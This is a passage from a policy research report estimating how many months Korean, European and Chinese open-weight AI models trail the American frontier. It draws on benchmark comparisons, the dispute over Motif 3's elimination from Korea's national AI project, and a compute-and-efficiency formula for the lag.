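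Few benchmarks include results for every important model. When a missing model would probably have crossed a threshold first, the study leaves out the measurement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the researchers overruled it only when they accepted measurements it had left out.

The gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. The two sets of tests share no benchmarks, so the trend is more credible than if only one set showed it.

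In the comments, a reader asked how one measurement could put Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, ten months behind on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The researchers replied that the model was less than ten months behind, but had closed a gap of about that length. For example, if the frontier reached 40% in January, 50% in April and 60% in July, and an open-weight model jumped from 35% to 60% in October, the study would record gaps of nine, six and three months, an average of six. Counting only from the highest level the model matched would give a gap of three months.

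The study's ranges are therefore longer than lags measured on release day, and they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's estimates. In October 2025 Epoch AI put open-weight models three months behind on the ECI, and its average for the period since January 2026 is four months. This one-month rise is consistent with the study's trend, although Epoch AI refitted the index between the two estimates. The difference of about four months between public and private tests is more reliable, because the study measured both in the same way.

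Over-tuning to public questions is probably part of the reason, but other causes could produce the same pattern:

- The private tests measure different abilities. Reasoning tests showed the longest gap of any category, and all three of them are private.
- Owners of private tests often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores.
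- OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and closed models have met the ARC-AGI puzzles through their developers' own servers. Both could have raised the scores of closed models.

It is therefore unknown how much of the four months comes from over-tuning. The researchers speculate that the gap in real work is even larger, because developers also train on the kinds of tasks that private tests contain.

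METR's private time-horizon tests gave a similar result for one model. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, could complete tasks of about 58 minutes half the time, which was level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model 8.4 months older. On the ECI it was level with o3, which was 6.7 months older.

### How far this applies to Korea and Europe

When the researchers repeated the analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, the results from July 2024 onwards hardly changed. The data include only the first open-weight model to cross a given threshold, and since 2024 that has seldom been a Korean, Canadian or French model, so the study in effect measures Chinese laboratories.

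Korean and European developers face some of the same pressures as Alibaba to tune their models for benchmarks. Korean teams competed for public money on a published index, and Mistral sells its models partly on their test results. A developer with little money may do less of this tuning than Alibaba, or may depend on it more. Nobody has run enough middle-power models on private tests to tell which.

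Adding the full four months to Motif 3's August 2026 lag would raise it from 6–8 months to 10–12 months, which is a reasonable upper estimate. Some of the questions in the Artificial Analysis Index were already private, and the correction of about three months for using the ECI instead probably covers part of the same effect, so the two corrections should not be added together.

### Korean models on Korean tests

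Two papers from 2024 provide some evidence of a home advantage. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) found that models designed for Korean did much better on Korean tests than models that were not, especially on questions about Korean society. *KULTURE Bench* (Wang, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) tested knowledge of Korean culture and ranked Naver's Clova X first overall, ahead of GPT-4, although GPT-4 did best on poetry, with 45.7%.

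By 2026 the advantage had gone, at least on general skills. 서 (2026), in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*, reported the results of a suite of 9,396 questions from Seoul National University:

| Area | Best foreign model | Best Korean model | Gap in points | Korean errors per foreign error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 99.12 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 95.41 (Kakao's Kanana 2) | 3.71 | 5.2 |
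| Hard science | 97.77 (GPT-5.5) | 88.52 (Kanana 2) | 9.25 | 5.1 |
| Mathematics | 96.29 (GPT-5.5) | 82.18 (SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 Light) | 14.11 | 4.8 |
| Common sense | 93.37 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 69.77 (LG's EXAONE 4.0) | 23.60 | 4.6 |
| Literary context | 98.76 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 86.65 (KT's Mi:dm 2.0) | 12.11 | 10.8 |
| Following instructions | 85.02 (Gemma 4 31B) | 76.58 (Kanana 2) | 8.44 | 1.6 |
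| Understanding emotions | 79.23 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 61.06 (EXAONE 4.0) | 18.17 | – |

*The last two columns are this report's own calculations. The scores for emotions are not percentages of correct answers.*

The gap in points between the best Korean model and the best foreign model is more than six times as large in common sense as in basic science. Yet in both areas the Korean model made about five mistakes for every one the foreign model made. Basic science is an easier test, so it leaves little room for a gap in points.

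These margins overstate how far Korea was behind in October 2026. Most of the Korean entrants dated from 2025, and EXAONE 4.0 is nine months older than Claude Opus 4.7. Several were also small, and none of the four large models from the second round of the national project was included. But size does not explain the whole gap, because Google's open-weight Gemma 4 has 31 billion parameters, about as many as EXAONE 4.0, and it beat every other model at following instructions. To calculate a Korean-language lag in months, researchers would have to give the same questions to American models from 2024 and 2025.

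The suite mostly tests general skills in Korean rather than knowledge of Korea. Seoul National University lists the science and common-sense sets, just over half of the questions, as translations of English benchmarks. *Constructing Korean Benchmark Suite for Reliable Evaluation of Foundation Models* warns that a literal translation can change a question's difficulty or even what it tests, so experts reviewed the translations and the researchers rewrote some tasks for Korean. The literary set is new, and the best Korean model made more errors on it, relative to the best foreign model, than on any other set. That counts against the idea that the Korean models lost their lead because questions were translated.

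Korean developers report better results from their own tests. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares its model with two Chinese ones on an in-house Korean benchmark of 1,800 questions. A.X K2 came first in two of four areas:

- In common sense it scored 57.5%, one point more than Qwen3.5.
- In following instructions it scored 71.7%, less than a point more than GLM-5.1.

These leads are small and SK Telecom designed the test, but they suggest that the company's lag behind Chinese open-weight models in everyday Korean was close to zero.

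Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) claims the highest Korean average of all the models it compares. The closed models in that comparison were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, which are small, fast models below the frontier. GPT-5.4 mini still provides a rough upper limit on the lag. It scores 148.7 on the ECI, a level the frontier passed with GPT-5 in August 2025. If GPT-5.4 mini is about as good in Korean as in general, Solar Open 2 was less than a year behind the frontier in Korean when Upstage released it in July 2026.

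A local developer's advantage may also be very narrow. *North or South?* (2026) tested 14 models on North Korean vocabulary and knowledge, with questions in English, South Korean and North Korean. K-EXAONE and Naver's HCX-007 were among the weakest in all three, although both come from South Korea, which shares most of its language with the North.

There is less evidence for Japan. LLM-jp beat GPT-3.5 in 2024, when GPT-3.5 was already old, and Swallow scored lower on average than Qwen3 on Japanese word problems. Neither result suggests that Japanese models have an advantage over current foreign models in Japanese. Two public leaderboards, Swallow and Nejumi, rank models on Japanese tasks. Readers could calculate Japan's lag in its own language from either one if it had scores for both a Japanese flagship model and a series of older American models.

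### Motif 3 and the Korean judges

Motif 3 had the highest index score of the four models in the second round of Korea's national project, but the science ministry eliminated it on 18 August 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 marks, experts for 35 and users for 25. The ministry at first published only averages and the gap between the best and worst teams. It released all the marks after Motif complained, and *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례* (장, 김 and 이, 2026) reported them on 27 August.

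| Part | Marks available | Motif | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Index | 25 | 11.9 | 11.9 (Motif) |
| Korean government tests | 15 | 12.7 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 29.5 (LG) |
| Users | 25 | 14.1 | About 19 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 70.6 (SK Telecom) |

Motif ranked first on the two benchmark parts combined, but last on the government tests and in the expert and user evaluations. It finished 3.2 marks behind LG, the lowest-scoring team to advance.

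How the ministry converted index scores into marks helped decide the result. It took a quarter of each score, so 47 points became just under 12 marks (Han, 2026, *Second Round of Dokpamo*), and Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth only four marks. If the ministry had given the best team the full 25 marks and the others a proportional share, Motif would have finished third, a little over one mark ahead of LG, and LG would have been eliminated instead. Motif complained about the conversion in its formal objection, according to Seoul Shinmun's *모티프 “성능 지표 1등인데 독파모 탈락”… 평가기준 공개 요청·이의 신청* (2026).

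Motif may have tuned its model to the index, which could explain the mixed results. AfterQuery, an American company that finds a model's weak areas and supplies data and training methods to improve them, announced that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif 3. 서 (2026), in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업*, noted that two of the four benchmarks in AfterQuery's announcement were in the index at the time and that a third had been in it earlier. Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, answered that a useful model has to handle many kinds of agent tasks, which takes data, and that scores rise because the model gets better at those tasks. Employees of competing companies told 장 and colleagues that Motif should publish its scores from before and after the work with AfterQuery.

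The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. Kim (2026), *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif’s Elimination*, reports the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, as saying that the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. Motif 3 is therefore unlikely to have learned the answers, but training on similar tasks may still have raised its score more than it improved its general ability.

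The government tests add little evidence against Motif. They cover seven areas, including mathematics, Korean and safety, and only 0.7 marks out of 15 separated the best and worst teams, but Motif led SK Telecom by 12 points on the index. All four models scored more than 84% on the government tests, so the tests may have been too easy to show differences between them.

The other explanation is that the judging was poor. Kan and colleagues object that the users knew which company's model they were testing, which could have favoured famous names. They also object that nobody has published the tasks or the standards the users applied. Kan and colleagues had also heard that some experts worried about foreign investors taking Motif's technology abroad, although the project required every team to publish its model.

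The expert marks are a weak measure of a model's ability. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Reveals Reasons for Motif’s Rejection*, reported that ten experts spent about five days on written reviews and interviews. Only 10 of their 35 marks were for technology and development strategy. The other 25 were for achievements, plans and the team's effect on the wider industry. LG and SK Telecom have an obvious advantage on these over a start-up of about 30 people, and a team can lose all 25 without its model being any further behind the frontier.

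The user trial is harder to dismiss. Motif scored almost five marks less than LG in it, which more than cancelled what it had gained on LG from the index. The ministry recruited 49 AI specialists and 185 members of the public, chosen at random from about 1,400 applicants, and told them to judge the content of the answers and ignore the design of the website. Fame alone does not explain Motif's result. A bias towards famous companies would favour LG, a household name that won the public vote, but Upstage is a start-up like Motif. Subtracting from the published totals shows that Upstage must have received about 18 of the 25 user marks, four more than Motif. Upstage may have had a more polished service, or its model may have been better at what the users asked for.

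이 (2026), in *독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*, defends the outcome on different grounds. The index uses mainly English text and doesn't involve real users, and Motif 3 had seen little large-scale commercial use. A project meant to supply Korean industry and government can reasonably take that into account. But this is an argument about which company deserves public money, and it doesn't establish how capable the model is.

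Motif's appeal failed on 10 September. The company had submitted six pages and received only a one-line notice of dismissal, according to Edaily's *6장 입장문 냈는데…독파모 이의제기에 돌아온 정부 답변은 ‘기각’ 한줄* (2026).

Neither explanation has been proved, and both may be partly true. The estimate of Korea's lag depends on the answer, because no other Korean model comes close to Motif 3 on the index. If Motif 3's real ability is no higher than Solar Pro 4's, Korea was 12 to 20 months behind in December 2026 instead of 10 to 12. A score on version 5 of the index would be good evidence, because Motif could not have prepared for most of the tests in that version. So would a trial in which users compared the four models without knowing their names.

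### Unreleased American models

Public tests miss the models that American laboratories have built but not released. Every published lag therefore starts its count too late:

lag behind the best existing model = published lag + time the leading laboratory had kept a model of that level to itself

The relevant delay is the one before the release of the older model that the follower has matched, not any delay in releasing the laboratory's newest model. If OpenAI kept the models that Motif 3 matched for six weeks before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, Motif 3 was about seven and a half to nine and a half months behind in August, not six to eight. The published figure is a lower bound in this respect. How much to add is guesswork, because laboratories rarely say when a model first reached a given level. Epoch AI's data include one system marked as unreleased, Google DeepMind's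 AI Co-Mathematician, but no score for it.

Laboratories behind the frontier also hold models back. In May 2026, Upstage announced a score for its Solar model before the model was finished. If a Korean laboratory and an American one each wait six weeks before a release, the delays cancel out, and the lag between their best internal models equals the published lag. The lower bound applies when a government compares a model it can use with the best one that exists anywhere, which is the comparison that matters for a security agency.

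Delays of this kind may be getting longer. Kan and colleagues point to the temporary ban on Fable 5 and the late release of GPT-5.6, and think it plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually stop selling access to their most capable models. The published lag would then understate the true one even more. If the public frontier stayed at its December 2026 level and a Korean model reached that level a year later, the daily rule would give a lag of zero, even though the laboratories' internal models would have had another year to improve.

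## Why the lag lasts and what could change it

Developers in Korea, Japan, Canada and Europe train their models with far less computing power than the American leaders. A short formula converts that shortage into months of lag. It is roughly right for Europe and China, but it predicts that Motif 3 would be more than two years behind the frontier in August 2026, when its measured lag was six to eight months. Most of the difference between the predicted and measured lag probably comes from what Motif could take from other developers' published work. The lag therefore depends on how much the leaders reveal as well as on computing power.

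### A formula for the lag

Suppose that a language model's capability depends on two things multiplied together: the amount of computation in its training, and efficiency, meaning how much capability each unit of computation buys. Efficiency rises as researchers find better methods and better data. Let the frontier's training computation grow by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor e. A follower that knows the same methods but has only 1/r of the frontier's computation is level with the frontier of some time ago:

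lag in years = ln r / ln(g × e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The growth in computation, g, is fairly well known. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at 5, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

Estimates of e differ much more. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* studied 231 models and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes e about 2.8. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3 from the falling prices of open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both alongside a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

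Other estimates are far from 3. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found only 1.6 when the data and the model's size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its much higher estimate on the models that reached each level of the Artificial Analysis Index with the least computation so far. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, considers a factor of ten or more possible and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

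A follower's lag depends on how fast the computation needed to match existing models falls. MIRI's estimate comes closest to measuring this rate, but it also counts gains from tuning models to the tests. The rate can vary greatly between developers. Fifteen months after GPT-4, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B nearly matched it with a seventh of the computation, an efficiency gain of almost five times a year, while Mistral Large 2's record implies hardly any gain.

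| Efficiency gain a year (e) | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Gundlach) | 13.3 | 26.6 | 35.9 |
| 3 (*The Price of Progress*) | 10.2 | 20.4 | 27.5 |
| 10 (a possibility, according to Epoch AI) | 7.1 | 14.1 | 19.1 |
| 60 (MIRI) | 4.8 | 9.7 | 13.1 |

*Predicted lag in months with g = 5. These and the other results of the formula are this report's own calculations.*

The uncertainty in g affects the lag much less. With e at 3 and r at 10, the lag is 11.1 months if g is 4 and 9.6 months if g is 6. The calculations below use a g of 5 and an e of 3 unless otherwise noted.

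### What it takes to stand still

If the ratio r stays the same, so does the lag. But to keep the ratio constant, a follower has to use five times as much computation every year, because the frontier does. If the follower's computation grows by a smaller factor f, it falls further behind:

growth in lag, in months per year = 12 × ln(g / f) / ln(g × e)

Epoch AI says quarterly sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year. A follower whose training computation grew at that rate would fall about three months further behind the frontier each year, and one whose computation stayed constant would fall about seven months further behind. Catching up is expensive because each doubling of the follower's computation relative to the frontier's shortens the lag by only three months, and a tenfold increase shortens it by about ten.

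In a first test, lags calculated from shares of the world's computing power come close to the measured ones. Negele and colleagues cite estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing performance, China 14% and the EU nearly 5%. The American lead of 15 to 1 over the EU gives a calculated lag of 12 months, and the lead of about 5 to 1 over China gives 7.4 months. Mistral's flagship models of December 2025 and April 2026 were about 11.5 and 12 to 13 months behind at release, and China's average lag from 2023 to 2025 was seven months.

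This agreement is partly luck, because the shares come from a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers, and no laboratory can use a whole region's processors for one model. Europe also does less training than its share of infrastructure suggests. Poleg found in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that American and Chinese models account for nearly all the estimated training computation in Epoch AI's database.

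### Motif 3's training bill

Motif 3 is a harder test because figures are available for this particular model. Kan and colleagues report that Motif had 768 of Nvidia's B200 processors, which together draw less than two megawatts. They estimate that all the computation for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million at current prices.

Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the model uses 13.2 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens in its main training run. By Epoch AI's usual method of estimating training computation, that run took 9.9 × 10^23 operations, one twenty-first of the figure for GPT-4. This estimate excludes the later stages of training, but even if those doubled the total, the predicted lag would fall by only three months.

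Leading laboratories seldom publish comparable figures. In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI, or 500 times Motif 3's total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* puts OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on computing for research and development at about $9 billion. That is 600 times Motif's $15 million, although OpenAI's spending covered many models and Motif's only one.

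The formula predicts a lag of 27.5 months for a ratio of 500. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the ratio in August 2026 would have been about 2,900 and the predicted lag 35 months. The measured lag was six to eight months on the Artificial Analysis Index, or nine to eleven with the rough correction for the ECI. Even with MIRI's 60-fold efficiency gain, the formula predicts a lag of 13 months.

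The ratio may be too high, because the largest training run does not always produce the best model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5, which it replaced. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. But this can explain only part of the discrepancy. For the lag to be six to eight months, frontier models would have to use only four to six times as much computation as Motif 3, and even that total is less than a third of what GPT-4 took in 2023.

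The rest must come from Motif getting more out of each operation than the formula allows. If the follower gets k times as much as the frontier does, the formula becomes:

lag in years = ln(r / k) / ln(g × e)

If r is 500, a lag of six to eight months requires k to be between about 80 and 130, and the longer, corrected lag requires it to be between about 40 and 65. A start-up of about 30 people is unlikely to have invented methods that much better than OpenAI's, so most of k probably came from methods it borrowed.

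### What Motif borrowed

About 70% of Motif 3's pretraining text came from Nemotron, a collection of data that NVIDIA filtered, partly generated and published. Motif also took most of its fine-tuning examples from NVIDIA's public collections. This data may be the most valuable thing Motif borrowed. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, and a developer that downloads a finished collection gets that progress without paying for the experiments behind it.

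Chinese laboratories supplied much of the design. Motif's attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones, builds on a memory-saving version from DeepSeek and adds a control from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. A technique from Moonshot's Kimi K2 keeps values in the attention calculations from growing too large during training. Motif also made its own improvements, and in a trial on models with about ten billion parameters, its attention design reached the same error rate as DeepSeek's with 9.2% less training text. By the formula, that saving amounts to about two weeks.

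Distillation is harder to assess, because Motif uses the word for a process within its own laboratory. It made seven specialists from one general model, six by reinforcement learning and one, for software engineering, by further fine-tuning. The general model then wrote answers, and the specialist for each subject rated every token:

training signal for a token = log(specialist's probability / general model's probability)

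Training raises a token's probability when the signal is positive and lowers it when the signal is negative. This combines the specialists' abilities in a single model, but it adds nothing from stronger models elsewhere, because every specialist started as a copy of the general model.

Outside models could still have contributed through the training data. Motif's data includes synthetic questions and answers, and its software specialist learned from model-written solutions that passed the tests. It is unclear how much of this came from models stronger than Motif's. American models did help select some of the material. For one specialist, Motif Technologies chose questions that GPT and Claude Opus models often fail to answer reliably.

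A comparison with GPT-4 suggests that much of Motif 3's advantage came after pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, Motif 3 scored 86.2% on MMLU, almost the same as OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in March 2023. It reached that score 41 months later with 1/21 of the computation, an efficiency gain of only about 2.4 times a year. The true gain was probably larger, because MMLU doesn't distinguish well between strong models, but this result isn't evidence of a hundredfold advantage.

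Kan and colleagues conclude that training a model near the best open-weight ones costs less than most people think, and that every major country could afford it. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, warns that similarly low figures for Chinese models mislead anyone who wants to lead. A leader also has to pay for the experiments that produce new methods, for larger runs, and for the AI agents that do much of its programming. The two positions are compatible, because fifteen million dollars can pay for a model some months behind the frontier as long as others pay to advance it and publish enough about how they did so.

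### Why the lag could grow

Negele and colleagues, whose study put Europe 6 to 12 months behind, expect the gap to widen because leading models are beginning to automate AI development. A laboratory with a better model can use it to build the next one sooner, so its lead can grow. In the formula, the leader's efficiency would grow faster than the follower's. If the leader's grew tenfold a year and the follower's threefold, the lag would lengthen by almost four months a year, even if the follower's computation grew as fast as the leader's.

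The argument assumes that the leaders keep the best tools to themselves. When a company sells access to its programming agent, a lab in Seoul or Paris gets much of the same help. Leicht points out that Anthropic had already limited the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and he expects a permanent follower would never have good enough agents of its own. Negele and colleagues give a plausible direction for the lag but don't estimate how fast it would change, which would depend largely on how long the leaders used their models internally before selling access.

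A shortage of computing power can also lower efficiency. AI systems produce more and more of the training data, and generating and checking it requires processors, so Negele and colleagues expect Europe to be at a disadvantage there too. They also expect the gap in computing infrastructure to stay constant or widen. The EU aims to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years, while the United States may triple its capacity between 2023 and 2027. By itself, that difference would add no more than about half a month of lag per year.

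The concentration of processors in a few companies matters more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year before, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding capacity faster than the world as a whole. A European or Korean developer can therefore fall further behind these two companies even if its country's share of the world's processors stays the same.

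In reporting the Korean science minister's plans, Kim contrasted domestic models of 300 to 750 billion parameters with foreign ones of several trillion. A model with ten times as many active parameters takes ten times as much computation to train on the same text, which is equivalent to about ten months of lag. If it is also trained on ten times as much text, the difference is about 20 months. But total size is a poor guide to training computation. Motif 3, for example, uses only 4% of its parameters at a time, and it outscored Korean models more than twice its size. The difference in size helps explain why Korea is behind, but it is weak evidence of whether Korea is falling further behind.

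The biggest risk is that followers lose the advantage they gain from frontier models. Leicht expects the best models to become available only to the US government and favoured buyers. Followers could then no longer distil those models or observe what they can do. If Motif lost nine-tenths of its extra efficiency as a result, its lag would grow by ten months, and if it lost all of it, the formula would again predict a lag of 27.5 months.

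Much of what Motif borrowed, however, came from NVIDIA and Chinese laboratories, which have their own reasons to publish. Kan and colleagues argue that NVIDIA needs many developers outside OpenAI and Anthropic, because it would otherwise depend on a handful of customers, most of which are designing their own chips. They are less confident that open-weight models will remain available, since licences are becoming more restrictive and developers could stop publishing at any time. If Chinese laboratories rely on distilling American frontier models, losing access to those models would slow them too, and indirectly slow Korean developers.

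### Why the lag could shrink

The frontier's growth in computation may slow. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* found that leading laboratories' training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, g would fall from 5 to about 3.6 unless laboratories added processors faster. A follower that still managed fivefold growth would then gain almost two months on the frontier each year.

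Korea could have the processors to do that. Kan and colleagues report that in July 2026 it announced a $919 billion plan for 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035, a timetable they consider aggressive but achievable. If computation at the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, a developer in Motif's position will need 125 times as much after three years to keep its lag constant. With today's chips and runs of the same length, that would take about 250 megawatts, or 3% of the capacity planned for 2029. Shortening the lag by ten months would take ten times as much power, or 30% of that capacity.

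The first share looks attainable, especially since Korea's separate frontier programme could be a customer. The second looks unlikely, because Kan and colleagues expect much of the capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. Korea also depends on American chips to fill the buildings, since it has no large domestic supplier of leading AI processors.

Several countries could instead pool their resources. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a proposal published by the Oxford Martin School, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that Europe and other mid-sized economies could pretrain a model and clean data together, and invite researchers working abroad to return. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They think the pooled computing power would probably be enough to produce frontier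 models within a few years, but that keeping up as the frontier advances would probably take much more investment.

The shares of world computing power support the first claim only if governments commit nearly all the computing power in their countries. Abecassis and colleagues use figures that give the EU 5% of the world total and all other countries except the United States and China another 5%. If the EU and those countries put their entire 10% into one project, it would have between two-thirds and all of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and would lag by less than two months. But companies and universities already use most of those processors. With a tenth of that combined computing power, the project would be 10 to 12 months behind, about where Mistral and Motif are in December 2026.

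A project that buys new processors avoids that problem at a much higher price. Leicht estimates the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips, almost 4,000 times as many processors as Motif had, and the data centres to hold them. Leicht warns that his hardware figures could be far off, but he is fairly confident of their order of magnitude. He also expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The cost of frontier training is growing faster than that, at 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI, so waiting could add more to the price than he expects.

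Leicht expects that the project would produce a model a few months behind the frontier soon after its first data centres open, and a frontier model perhaps two years after launch. He considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely founders because he doubts that Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably side with the project against American pressure. The United States could also block sales of the chips the project needs. Leicht does not think governments will pay for it.

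Even if they did, reaching the frontier would not be enough. Leicht estimates that a frontier model needs a successor about three months after it is finished. American companies can finance that successor from their sales, but a joint project without comparable income would need more public money every year. If the project stopped adding computing power, it would fall seven months behind within a year, according to the formula.
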